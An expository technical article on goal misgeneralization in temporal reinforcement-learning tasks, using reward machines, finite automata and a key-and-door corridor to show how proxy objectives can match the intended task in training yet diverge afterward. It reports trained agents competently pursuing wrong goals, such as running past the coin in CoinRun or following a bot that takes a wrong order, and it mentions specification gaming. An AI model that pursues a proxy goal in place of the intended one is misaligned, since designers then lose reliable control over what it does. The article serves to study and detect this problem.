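# Finite-memory proxy objectives that match a temporal task only in training

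## Temporal tasks, reward machines and goal misgeneralization

Success in a temporal task depends on which events occur and in what order. Examples include fetching a key and then opening a door, and patrolling four rooms in a fixed sequence. Designers often train agents for these tasks by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Sometimes the agent ends up pursuing a different objective from the one its reward expresses. In a temporal task, this substitute objective can also depend on the order of events, so it may match the designer's objective on every sequence that came up in training but differ from it on a new one.

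Research on reward machines provides an exact notation for objectives that depend on the order of events. Research on goal misgeneralization describes agents that competently pursue the wrong goal even though they were trained with correct rewards.

### The environment and its events

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) write an MDP as a tuple $\langle S, A, r, p, \gamma \rangle$, where $S$ is a finite set of states and $A$ is a finite set of actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives the reward $r(s, a, s')$. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, where a reward that arrives $k$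 steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$.

A process is Markov if its current state contains everything from the past that matters for what comes next. In an MDP this applies to rewards as well as transitions, so a Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Temporal tasks easily break this condition. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a small grid representing an office building, where the agent picks up coffee at one location and delivers it to another. Suppose the state records only the agent's position. The step from the corridor into the office should earn 1 if the agent has already picked up coffee and 0 otherwise, but $s$, $a$ and $s'$ are the same in both cases, so any function $r(s, a, s')$ gives them the same reward.

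One remedy is to let the reward depend on the whole past. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) defines reward as a function of the full trajectory of states and actions, and treats the Markov reward as the special case that depends only on the last transition. This definition is general enough for any temporal task, but the number of possible trajectories is unlimited, so a designer could not write down an arbitrary function over all of them. Reward machines make the problem manageable by reducing the trajectory to its relevant events and then keeping only a bounded summary of those events.

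The labelling function assigns to each transition the set of high-level events that occur on it. In the office grid, these events include reaching the coffee, the mail, the office or one of four marked locations. On most steps the set is empty. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, use a simpler variant that attaches exactly one label to each state. Their running example is a grid of 16 cells divided into four rooms, A to D, where each cell is labelled with the letter of its room. An agent that passes through three cells of room A, one of B and one of C produces the label sequence AAABC.

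An event history is the sequence of task-relevant events that have occurred so far in an episode. Two trajectories through different cells can have the same event history, and an objective stated in events must then treat them alike. The choice of which events to label is therefore part of the task's definition. For example, if the designer does not label coffee spills, a reward that depends only on events cannot penalize them.

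### Finite automata and reward machines

The bounded summary comes from automata theory. A deterministic finite automaton consists of an alphabet of symbols, a finite set of states, an initial state, a transition function that maps each state and symbol to a next state, and a subset of accepting states. The automaton starts in its initial state and applies the transition function to each symbol of a sequence in order. It accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state.

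Three states are enough for the key-and-door task. In $q_0$ the agent has no key, in $q_1$ it has one, and in $q_2$ it has opened the door with it. The event "key" leads from $q_0$ to $q_1$, the event "door" leads from $q_1$ to $q_2$, and every other event leaves the state unchanged. Only $q_2$ is accepting. The sequence "key, door" ends in $q_2$, but "door, key" ends in $q_1$, so the automaton rejects it. The sequence "door, door, key" also ends in $q_1$. Since the automaton retains only its current state, it processes whatever follows these last two sequences identically.

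Designers can also state a temporal task in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), which has operators such as "next" and "until". Any LTLf formula can be translated into a deterministic finite automaton for the same task, a standard result restated in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) gives the construction for a more expressive relative of LTLf. The construction first builds a nondeterministic automaton whose states are sets of subformulas, then converts it into an equivalent deterministic automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

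An automaton of this kind only sorts sequences into accepted and rejected ones. Reinforcement learning needs a number at every step, and Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the reward machine to provide it. In its simple form a reward machine has four parts:

- a finite set $U$ of states, here called memory states to keep them apart from the states of the environment;
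- an initial memory state $u_0$;
- a transition function $\delta_u$, which maps a memory state and a label to the next memory state;
- an output function $\delta_r$, which maps a memory state and a label to a reward.

Some versions add terminal memory states, which end the episode. The general form outputs a Markov reward function at each step instead of a number. The simple form is enough for tasks stated purely in terms of events.

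Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a general reward machine with a single memory state can express any Markov reward. With more memory states, the reward for the same transition can depend on what happened earlier, provided that a finite set of regular expressions can describe the difference. No reward machine can keep an exact count of visits to a location if the count can grow without limit. An objective that a reward machine can express is a finite-memory objective, meaning that its reward depends on the event history only through finitely many memory states.

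### A run through the patrol machine

In the patrol task from the 2018 paper, the agent must visit A, B, C and D in that order and then repeat the round. The task's reward machine has four memory states, one for each stage of the round.

| Memory state | Event that changes it | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | A | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | B | $u_2$ | 0 |
| $u_2$ | C | $u_3$ | 0 |
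| $u_3$ | D | $u_0$ | 1 |

Any other event leaves the memory state unchanged and earns 0. On the history AAABC, the machine starts in $u_0$. The first A takes it to $u_1$, and the second and third leave it there. B then takes it to $u_2$ and C to $u_3$. Shehab and colleagues report the same sequence for this run, $u_0, u_1, u_1, u_1, u_2, u_3$. All the rewards so far are 0. If the agent now enters room D, it receives 1 and the machine returns to $u_0$.

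In the history ACBD, A moves the machine to $u_1$, where C has no effect. B then moves it to $u_2$, where D has no effect, so the agent has visited all four rooms without earning a reward. The machine is still in $u_2$, so the agent earns the reward of 1 if it then visits C followed by D. The English instruction "patrol A, B, C and D in order" doesn't specify whether a detour spoils the round, but under this machine a detour only takes extra time.

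The environment, not the machine, determines which of these histories can occur. Shehab and colleagues also study a version of the grid with a hallway, labelled H, between the rooms. There the shortest history that reaches $u_3$ is AHBHC, and ABC is impossible. A history is attainable if some behaviour could produce it in the given environment. Xu and colleagues note that several reward machines can encode the same reward function for an MDP. These machines agree on every label sequence that the MDP permits but may disagree on others, so the attainable histories do not single out one machine.

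### The product of environment and reward machine

The patrol reward is not Markov on the 16 cells of the grid, because a step into room D earns 1 if the agent has visited A, B and C in order since the last reward, and 0 otherwise. The reward becomes Markov when the state includes the memory state as well as the agent's cell.

The product of an MDP and a reward machine is a new MDP whose states are pairs $(s, u)$ of an environment state and a memory state. The actions stay the same. From the pair $(s, u)$, action $a$ leads to the pair $(s', u')$ with probability

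$$p'\big((s', u') \mid (s, u), a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the labelling function, and the reward for the move is

$$r'\big((s, u), a, (s', u')\big) = \delta_r\big(u, L(s, a, s')\big).$$

The environment moves as before, and the machine updates its memory state using the label of each transition. If the machine has terminal memory states, it stays in any it reaches, and the reward from then on is 0.

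The reward is now Markov because it depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair. The label $L(s, a, s')$ depends only on the current transition. The memory state $u$ depends on the past, since it results from applying $\delta_u$ to every earlier label in turn, but it is part of the current pair. The same reasoning applies to the transition probabilities, so the product is an ordinary MDP. Any policy on the pairs has the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original environment with its reward machine, so a solution of one is a solution of the other.

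The product for the patrol grid has at most 16 × 4 = 64 states. Tabular Q-learning is a basic algorithm that keeps an estimate of long-run reward for each state and action. It would fail on the cells alone, because each estimate would have to cover four different stages of the round. On pairs of cell and stage, it has its usual guarantee of converging to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every pair.

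That guarantee holds only if the algorithm receives the current memory state as an input. An agent that observes only the environment must track its progress in some other way, and the construction does not ensure that it tracks the same thing as the designer's machine. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why an agent may need memory. The agent may have an incomplete view of its surroundings, or the task itself may require it to remember its progress. A patrolling agent that knows its exact cell still needs memory for the second reason.

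### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization for an agent that is trained on a reward $R$ and then placed in an environment that differs in some respect from the training environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward $R'$. The paper calls $R$ the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioural objective. Requiring capable behaviour excludes the more ordinary failure in which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings gets stuck or flails about. The paper also gives a formal test that compares goal-directed explanations of the behaviour with mechanical ones. The definition requires both $R$ and $R'$ to be Markov rewards, which is a real restriction for temporal tasks.

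The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues is CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels in which the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for getting the coin and 0 for everything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the coin was placed at random during testing, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. In training, "move right" and "go to the wall" had both earned exactly the same reward as "get the coin", and it took further experiments to favour "move right" over "go to the wall" as the explanation for the agent's behaviour. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

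The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent earned it only for reaching the coin, both in training and at test time. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, contrast this with specification gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the designer's reward. A designer can correct a flawed reward, but CoinRun's reward needed no correction. Several objectives earned equal reward in the training levels, and the agent happened to learn the wrong one. More varied levels help because pursuing the coin then earns more reward than pursuing the other objectives.

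In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, with a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake. During training an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too and accumulated negative rewards, even though it could observe them. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of ability. The intended task is temporal, but the goal that replaced it, following the partner, is defined without reference to the order of the spheres.

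A substitute goal can also be temporal. Suppose that in a variant of the patrol task, a one-way corridor leads the agent through A, B, C and D and back to A during training. A second reward machine, with only two memory states, outputs 1 whenever the agent reaches D after A, whatever it visits in between. Along the corridor, this machine and the patrol machine give the same reward at every step. An agent that had learned the two-state objective would complete every round and correctly receive the full reward. If someone later opened a door from A straight to D, the agent would take it, and the patrol machine would output 0.

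## What it means for a proxy to match the intended task on training histories

The intended task is the objective the designer wants the agent to pursue, in training and afterwards. A proxy objective is a different objective that agrees with the intended task on the training histories, which are the event histories that occurred in training and all their prefixes. The patrol machine and its two-state substitute are one such pair. A shorter task, small enough to check by hand, has several proxies.

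### The key-and-door corridor

A corridor has six cells in a row, numbered 0 to 5, with a wall at each end. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step. A key lies in cell 2. A door is in the side wall at cell 5, so it never blocks the agent's way. The event "key" occurs each time the agent enters the key's cell, and the event "door" occurs each time it enters the door's cell. The state records only the agent's location.

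The intended task is to reach the door after the key. One proxy rewards reaching both in any order. Another only requires reaching the door. A third requires the key to be the first event of the episode and the door to come later. Each objective gives a reward of 1 once and 0 from then on. The last two columns of the table give the next memory state and the reward. A step without an event leaves the memory state unchanged and gives a reward of 0.

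| Objective | Memory state | On "key" | On "door" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended task | $u_0$: no key yet | $u_1$, 0 | $u_0$, 0 |
| | $u_1$: key collected | $u_1$, 0 | $u_2$, 1 |
| | $u_2$: paid | $u_2$, 0 | $u_2$, 0 |
| Any order | $v_0$: neither event yet | $v_1$, 0 | $v_2$, 0 |
| | $v_1$: key only | $v_1$, 0 | $v_3$, 1 |
| | $v_2$: door only | $v_3$, 1 | $v_2$, 0 |
| | $v_3$: paid | $v_3$, 0 | $v_3$, 0 |
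| Door alone | $w_0$: no door yet | $w_0$, 0 | $w_1$, 1 |
| | $w_1$: paid | $w_1$, 0 | $w_1$, 0 |
| Key first | $x_0$: no event yet | $x_1$, 0 | $x_3$, 0 |
| | $x_1$: key came first | $x_1$, 0 | $x_2$, 1 |
| | $x_2$: paid | $x_2$, 0 | $x_2$, 0 |
| | $x_3$: spoiled | $x_3$, 0 | $x_3$, 0 |

The paid and spoiled states of the key-first machine both output 0 forever, so three states would be enough to produce the same rewards. The table lists them separately because one means success and the other failure.

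The agent has to cross cell 2 to reach cell 5, so every event history in this corridor begins with the key. On any history that begins with the key, all four machines output 1 at the first door and 0 at every other event. Discounting makes earlier rewards worth more, so an agent that maximizes any of the four objectives walks five steps to the right.

Now swap the key and the door, putting the door at cell 2 and the key at cell 5. Suppose each agent knows the new layout, still maximizes its own objective, and stops when it has nothing left to earn. The intended agent walks past the door, collects the key after five steps, and goes back three steps to the door.

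| Objective | Behaviour after the swap | Rewards on door, key, door | Shortest history that distinguishes it from the intended task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended task | 8 steps | 0, 0, 1 | none |
| Any order | stops after 5 steps | 0, 1, 0 | door, key |
| Door alone | stops after 2 steps | 1, 0, 0 | door |
| Key first | can't earn anything | 0, 0, 0 | door, key, door |

A distinguishing history is one on which two objectives give different rewards. The history "door, key, door" produces four different reward sequences, so one episode with that history would distinguish all four objectives. Distinguishing histories need not be long. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two different reward machines with $m$ and $n$ memory states always differ on some history of at most $m + n + 1$ events.

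After the swap, the door always comes before the key, so every behaviour is equally good by the key-first agent's objective. The agent might stand still, or it might complete the intended task by accident. An observer who saw it stand still would have trouble telling whether it had the wrong objective or had lost the ability to do the task.

Whether a proxy matches the intended task also depends on the time limit. In the swapped corridor, the history "door, key, door" takes eight steps. If every episode ended after seven, the key-first objective and the intended task would still agree on every possible history, since both would always give a reward of 0. The same 2024 paper accounts for this by calling a trajectory *m*-attainable if it has at most $m$ steps and each has positive probability.

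### Three grades of agreement

Two objectives can agree in training to different degrees:

- **Agreement on attainable histories.** They give equal rewards on every attainable history of the training environment.
- **Agreement on visited histories.** They give equal rewards on the training histories, but perhaps not on others that the agent could have produced.
- **Agreement in optimal behaviour.** The same behaviour is best for both, even if they reward it differently along the way.

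The four objectives agree on all attainable histories in the original corridor. Xu and colleagues reported a similar case in an experiment with an algorithm that infers a reward machine while learning a policy. They ran it on a simulated car that had to cross a residential area while obeying right-of-way rules. In a typical run, the final inferred machine differed from the true one, but the two were equivalent on every label sequence that the map allowed, and the car still learned an optimal policy.

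Agreement on visited histories is weaker. Suppose the agent starts in cell 3 of the original corridor, one step from the key and two from the door, and learns only from recordings in which someone fetches the key first. Every recorded history begins with the key, so the four objectives still fit. But the agent could have walked right, producing the history "door", for which the intended task gives a reward of 0 and the door-alone objective gives 1. More exploration would have exposed this difference.

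An objective can agree with the intended task in optimal behaviour while rewarding different events. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 for the first key and another 1 for the first door. In the original corridor, its best plan is still to walk five steps right, although it gives a reward at step 2 and the intended task doesn't. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a one-way version of this agreement, calling a training level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level can never penalize an agent that pursues the proxy optimally. The paper's goals are Markov rewards, but the definition also applies to reward machines if policies may depend on the event history. Shehab and colleagues define a two-way version for reward machines, called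 policy equivalence.

One experiment by Shah and colleagues comes close to this last kind of agreement. Their agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were almost always present in the 25-step training episodes, so concentrating on shields was a good strategy. In the 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It had never received a reward for a shield, so its rewards were enough to rule out "collect shields" as the objective, but an agent that pursued shields still did well in training.

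Agreement on attainable histories implies the other two kinds. If the two objectives give the same reward on every history that any behaviour can produce, every policy has the same return under both, so the same policies are optimal. The two weaker kinds don't imply each other. With the recordings that start in cell 3, the door-alone objective agrees with the intended task on every visited history, but its best plan is to walk right, which is not the best plan for the intended task. In the original corridor, the objective with separate rewards for key and door has the same best plan as the intended task but disagrees with it at the first key of every successful episode.

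Definitions of goal misgeneralization usually require only agreement in behaviour. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) require the agent's policy to approximately match the best policies for both rewards in the training environments, but only the best policy for the wrong reward in the test environments. Their example, the game CoinRun, meets the stricter condition that the two rewards are equal in training.

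### Why exploration cannot separate some objectives

Let $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ be reward machines that agree on every attainable history of an environment. A learning algorithm is any rule, possibly a random one, that chooses each action based on the record of all past states, actions, events and rewards. The algorithm may run any number of episodes.

*Claim.* The record has the same probability distribution whether the rewards come from $\mathcal{A}$ or from $\mathcal{B}$.

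*Proof.* Before the first step the record is empty, so the claim holds. Suppose that it holds after $n$ steps. Given any particular record, the algorithm chooses its next action with the same probabilities in both cases, because it has nothing else to go on. The environment then moves to $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which doesn't depend on the reward machine, and the labelling function assigns the same event. The resulting event history is attainable, since it has just occurred, so $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ output the same reward. The claim therefore holds after $n + 1$ steps. ∎

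Everything the algorithm computes from the record, including the final weights of a neural network, then has the same distribution in both cases. With a fixed random seed, the two trained agents are identical. The proof holds for any amount of exploration, any network size and any number of episodes.

If an algorithm trained in the original corridor on the intended reward produces an agent that takes the correct eight steps after the swap, training it there on the any-order reward would produce the same agent. After the swap, that agent would earn the any-order reward in five steps, then take three more steps that add no reward. If the agent instead stopped after five steps, it would still earn the any-order reward but would earn nothing on the intended task.

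The result of Xu and colleagues fits within this limit. They prove that, with long enough episodes, the basic version of their algorithm almost surely learns a machine equivalent to the true one on all attainable label sequences, and they make no claim about unattainable ones. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* begins its convergence proof by assuming that every label sequence is attainable. Under that assumption, for any wrong machine, an agent that explores thoroughly eventually meets a history that distinguishes it from the true one. The corridor violates the assumption because no behaviour in it can produce "door" as the first event.

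The proof assumes that the learner has no other source of information about the objective. Access to the designer's memory state would provide such information, because the intended machine changes state at the key and the door-alone machine doesn't. Q-learning for reward machines, as Xu and colleagues describe it, uses even more information. It is given the whole machine, and after each step it updates its reward estimates for every memory state, including those the agent isn't in. In the corridor, it would compute that reaching the door without the key earns nothing, even though the agent never does this there.

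When the training rewards alone can't determine which task is intended, a person can also supply the missing information. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore test levels without rewards and used an algorithm to derive two hypotheses about the reward, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A human overseer could then choose between them by comparing two images. After further training on the correct hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 59.13% for a standard agent.

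### The argument and its premises

The case for expecting order-dependent proxies in trained agents rests on five premises:

1. The intended task needs memory, because no Markov reward on the given states can express it.
2. Training omits some orderings of events.
3. Other finite-memory objectives then fit the training histories as well as the intended task does.
4. The learner's bias, and not the reward, chooses among the objectives that fit.
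5. It is apt to describe the trained agent as pursuing the objective chosen in this way.

If all five conditions hold and the bias favours a proxy, an agent trained with correct rewards will competently pursue the wrong objective when events occur in a new order.

**The task needs memory.** One can prove this for a given task and set of states. The swapped corridor works like the coffee delivery, since the step from cell 3 into cell 2 earns 1 only if the agent already has the key. The premise fails if the state already contains the relevant part of the past, as in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with more keys than chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The screen displayed the agent's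 keys in a corner, so it didn't need to remember which ones it had collected.

**Training omits some orderings.** Anyone with the training logs can check whether this holds. The omission doesn't have to be complete. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that, when returns lie between 0 and 1 and at most a share $\varepsilon$ of training levels count against the proxy, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible training return and still pursues the proxy optimally after deployment. For example, if one training corridor in a hundred had the door before the key, the door-alone agent would lose at most 0.01 in average return. The theorem doesn't model which policy training is likely to find. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of levels helped a great deal.

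If some history never occurs in training, even as the beginning of a longer one, then a proxy can match the intended task on every training history and still differ from it elsewhere. A reward machine can track both the intended task and how much of the missing history has occurred so far, and add 1 to the reward if the agent completes that history exactly. This takes only finitely many memory states. It is therefore easy to show that proxies exist, but most of those built this way are contrived, and nobody would expect an agent to learn them. The argument depends heavily on which proxies a learner would favour.

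When objectives agree on all attainable histories, the proof above shows that the reward can't distinguish between them. Which one is learned depends on the learner's bias, and that bias varies between learners. The basic algorithm of Xu and colleagues always infers the smallest reward machine consistent with its sample of past episodes, although for their experiments they replaced this step with a faster method that doesn't guarantee the smallest. In the original corridor, if episodes continue after the reward is given, the smallest machine that fits is the two-state door-alone machine, so a preference for simplicity produces a proxy. Langosco and colleagues suggest that neural networks also tend to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended objective, or that give rewards more often.

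Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, instead assume that training picks a reward function uniformly at random from the training-compatible goal set. This set contains all reward functions for which the agent's actions in the states visited during training are optimal. They present the assumption as a simplification, and experiments give reasons to doubt it.

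Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, followed up an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. The agent learns to reach a yellow line and then must choose between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. They trained 100 agents with the same reward and procedure, varying only the random seed, which set the initial network weights and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred the gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. The network receives images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. The most likely explanation is that each agent relied on one of these two channels, since either was enough to find a yellow line.

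The bias is also partly predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, some on one goal and others on two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Nothing in training constrained these choices, yet in about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first goal persisted after training on the second. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas the agents of Langosco and colleagues mostly followed colour, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the set-up. This evidence all concerns visible features and doesn't show which of several order-dependent objectives a network would favour.

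**The agent pursues its choice.** Shah and colleagues require only that the agent's behaviour be consistent with a goal, not that the agent represent the goal internally or desire to achieve it. Even so, one test may not be enough, because an agent that has merely learned to keep moving right will also reach cell 5 after five steps in the swapped corridor, as the any-order agent does.

### Order-dependent proxies and visible features

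Unlike most of the corridor proxies, the proxies in the colour and shape experiments don't require memory. A single image shows whether an object is yellow, so a network without memory can act on a colour proxy. The agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek had no recurrent connections, which networks usually use to carry information from one step to the next. In the corridor, the agent's location doesn't show whether the key came before the door. To act on the any-order or key-first objective in general, an agent needs some trace of what has already happened.

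The door-alone objective is a borderline case because it needs memory only to track whether the reward has already been given. If episodes ended at that point, it would need no memory and would resemble "move right" in CoinRun, a proxy that the agent can pursue from what it currently observes.

The two kinds of proxy also call for different tests. An unfamiliar combination of features, such as a red line beside a yellow gem, can expose a colour proxy. An order-dependent proxy can be exposed even when every cell and object is where it was in training, because the order of events can still change. For example, if the key stays at cell 2 and the door at cell 5, and the agent starts in cell 4, the intended agent goes left for the key and then right to the door, which takes five steps. The any-order agent goes right to the door and then left for the key, which takes four. The door-alone agent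 stops at the door after one step.

Changing how the corridors look doesn't change the order in which the agent reaches the key and the door. Training with keys and doors of a hundred colours would work against a colour proxy, but as long as the agent started at the left wall with the key between it and the door, it would still reach the key first in every corridor.

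## When training histories determine the task automaton

In the original corridor, exploration can never distinguish the four objectives, because every history there begins with the key. With a richer set of histories, the rewards can determine the objective completely. Automata theory gives exact conditions for this when the learner observes every event correctly, receives rewards without noise and tries to recover the machine that produces them. The problem is harder for a learner that sees only behaviour, not rewards.

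Each corridor objective gives a reward of 1 once, so the theory of deterministic finite automata, also called acceptors, applies directly. A history is accepted if the reward has arrived by its end, so the "paid" memory state is the only accepting state. Two such objectives give the same rewards on a history exactly when their acceptors agree on the history and all its prefixes.

### Which histories need the same memory state

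Two histories are Myhill-Nerode equivalent if every continuation earns the same rewards after one as after the other. In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed that the smallest machine for an objective has exactly one memory state for each class of equivalent histories.

If two histories lead a machine to the same memory state, the machine processes every continuation identically, so the histories are equivalent. Inequivalent histories therefore need different memory states. We can build a machine by making each class a memory state and having the event $e$ lead from the class of a history $h$ to the class of $he$, which is $h$ with $e$ added. The choice of $h$ within its class doesn't matter, because adding the same event to two equivalent histories gives two equivalent histories. If there are finitely many classes, the result is a reward machine, and any other machine of the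 same size differs from it only in the names of its states. An objective that gives 1 whenever the agent has reached the key and the door equally often has infinitely many classes, so no reward machine can express it.

Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to memory states, treating two as equivalent if every label sequence produces the same rewards from both. They prove that equivalent memory states have the same optimal action values. When their algorithm replaces one inferred machine with another, it can therefore reuse what it has learned about how to act in equivalent states.

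The intended task in the corridor has three classes, which three short histories represent:

- After the empty history, "door" earns 0.
- After "key", it earns 1, so this history belongs to a different class.
- After "key, door", another "door" earns 0, which separates this history from "key". The continuation "key, door" separates it from the empty history, since it earns 1 after the empty history and nothing here.

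Every other history is equivalent to one of these three. For instance, "door, door" is equivalent to the empty history.

The first comparison depends on the history "door", which the original corridor can't produce. The only continuations available after both the empty history and "key" begin with another key, and they earn the same rewards after either history. Training therefore gives no reason to keep the two histories in separate memory states. A learner that merges them gets the door-alone machine, because the merged state must give 1 on "door" to match the reward for "key, door".

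### How long a distinguishing history can be

If two acceptors with $m$ and $n$ memory states differ on some history, they differ on one with at most $m + n - 2$ events.

The proof sorts all $m + n$ memory states into groups. Two states share a group if every continuation of up to $k$ events leads both to acceptance or both to rejection. At $k = 0$ there are two groups, the accepting states and the rest. If there were only one, the acceptors would both accept everything or both reject everything, so they could not disagree. As $k$ increases, groups can split but never merge.

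If no group splits at some step, none splits later. A continuation that separates two states after its first event must separate the two states to which that event leads. If longer continuations separate no new pairs at one step, they have no new pairs to work with at the next. The number of groups therefore grows by at least one at every step until it stops growing for good. It starts at two and can't exceed $m + n$, so it has stopped by $k = m + n - 2$. If the two initial states still share a group at that point, the acceptors agree on every history. ∎

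Reward machines give rewards on transitions, so a continuation with no events cannot distinguish their states. The first split therefore comes at $k = 1$, and the bound is $m + n - 1$. For acceptors, Xu and colleagues quote a slightly loose bound of $m + n - 1$. They convert each reward machine into an acceptor with one extra memory state. Applying their bound to two such acceptors gives $m + n + 1$, the bound proved for reward machines in the 2024 paper on large language models.

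The intended task and the any-order objective have three and four memory states as acceptors, so histories of up to five events are enough to distinguish them. With two events to choose from, there are

$$1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63$$

such histories, including the empty one. If a learner knew the correct reward for all 63, no acceptor with up to four memory states could fit them unless it agreed with the intended task everywhere. In the original corridor, training can show at most 32 of them, namely the empty history and the 31 that begin with the key. The other 31 begin with the door, and they include "door, key", the shortest history that separates these two objectives.

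The number of histories rises quickly for larger tasks. For two five-state acceptors and four kinds of event, the length bound is eight events, which gives $(4^9 - 1)/3 = 87{,}381$ histories. Each episode also gives the rewards for all its prefixes, so $4^8 = 65{,}536$ episodes, one for each sequence of eight events, would cover them all. That is feasible in a fast simulator if the environment permits every sequence, but ordinary training does not go through them systematically.

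### Searching pairs of memory states

If both machines are known, comparing them takes much less work. The synchronised product runs the two machines side by side on the same events, and each of its states is a pair of memory states. The intended and any-order machines have 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs. If we start from $(u_0, v_0)$ and follow both events from every new pair, we reach five of them.

| Pair | Shortest history that reaches it | On "key" | On "door" | Visited in the original corridor |
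|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(u_0, v_0)$ | none needed | $(u_1, v_1)$ | $(u_0, v_2)$ | yes |
| $(u_1, v_1)$ | key | no change | $(u_2, v_3)$ | yes |
| $(u_2, v_3)$ | key, door | no change | no change | yes |
| $(u_0, v_2)$ | door | $(u_1, v_3)$ | no change | no |
| $(u_1, v_3)$ | door, key | no change | $(u_2, v_3)$ | no |

In the pair $(u_1, v_3)$, the any-order machine has already given its reward and the intended machine hasn't. This is the only reachable pair in which one machine accepts and the other rejects, and training never visits it. A search that tries shorter histories first finds "door, key" as soon as it reaches this pair. For two five-state machines with four events, the search examines at most 25 pairs and 100 transitions, compared with 87,381 histories.

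Including the environment in the search shows whether the two machines can disagree in that environment. Each state of the larger product combines an environment state with a pair of memory states, so the corridor's product has at most 6 × 12 = 72 states. Starting from cell 0 in the original layout, the agent can reach only 13 of these states, and the two machines give equal rewards on every move from those states. This proves that training under these conditions can't separate the two objectives.

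The same construction limits how long an agent needs to explore. A shortest route to a disagreement never repeats a triple, so in an environment with $|S|$ states it takes at most $|S|mn$ steps, or 72 in any six-cell corridor. Xu and colleagues derive a bound of $2^{|S|}(m + n + 2) - 1$, or 575 for the corridor. Their bound is larger here because they first convert the environment into a deterministic automaton over labels, which can increase the number of states exponentially.

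A designer can use these searches to check a suspected proxy before training. But the searches require both automata, and a trained network's objective isn't given as an automaton.

### Learning a machine from examples and queries

When the learner has only histories and rewards, what it can recover depends on who chooses the histories. E. Mark Gold's 1967 model, identification in the limit, allows the histories to come in any order. The learner receives labelled histories one at a time and names a machine after each. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the same correct machine.

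A simple strategy achieves this for finite automata. The learner lists all machines from smallest to largest and always names the first that fits every history so far. Only finitely many wrong machines come before the correct one, and each eventually conflicts with some history. The learner can't tell when it has reached the correct machine, because the histories it has seen can't rule out a later conflict. The strategy depends on every possible history eventually arriving, but in the corridor no history that begins with the door ever arrives.

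The convergence proof of Xu and colleagues is similar but covers only attainable histories. Their algorithm keeps every episode whose rewards contradict its current machine, then infers the smallest machine that fits all the kept episodes. The inferred machines never shrink, never exceed the size of the true machine and never recur, so the algorithm can change its machine only finitely many times. If the final machine were wrong on some attainable history, it would also be wrong on one short enough to fit in an episode. The agent takes random actions often enough that it would almost surely produce that history eventually, and the algorithm would then have to change its machine again.

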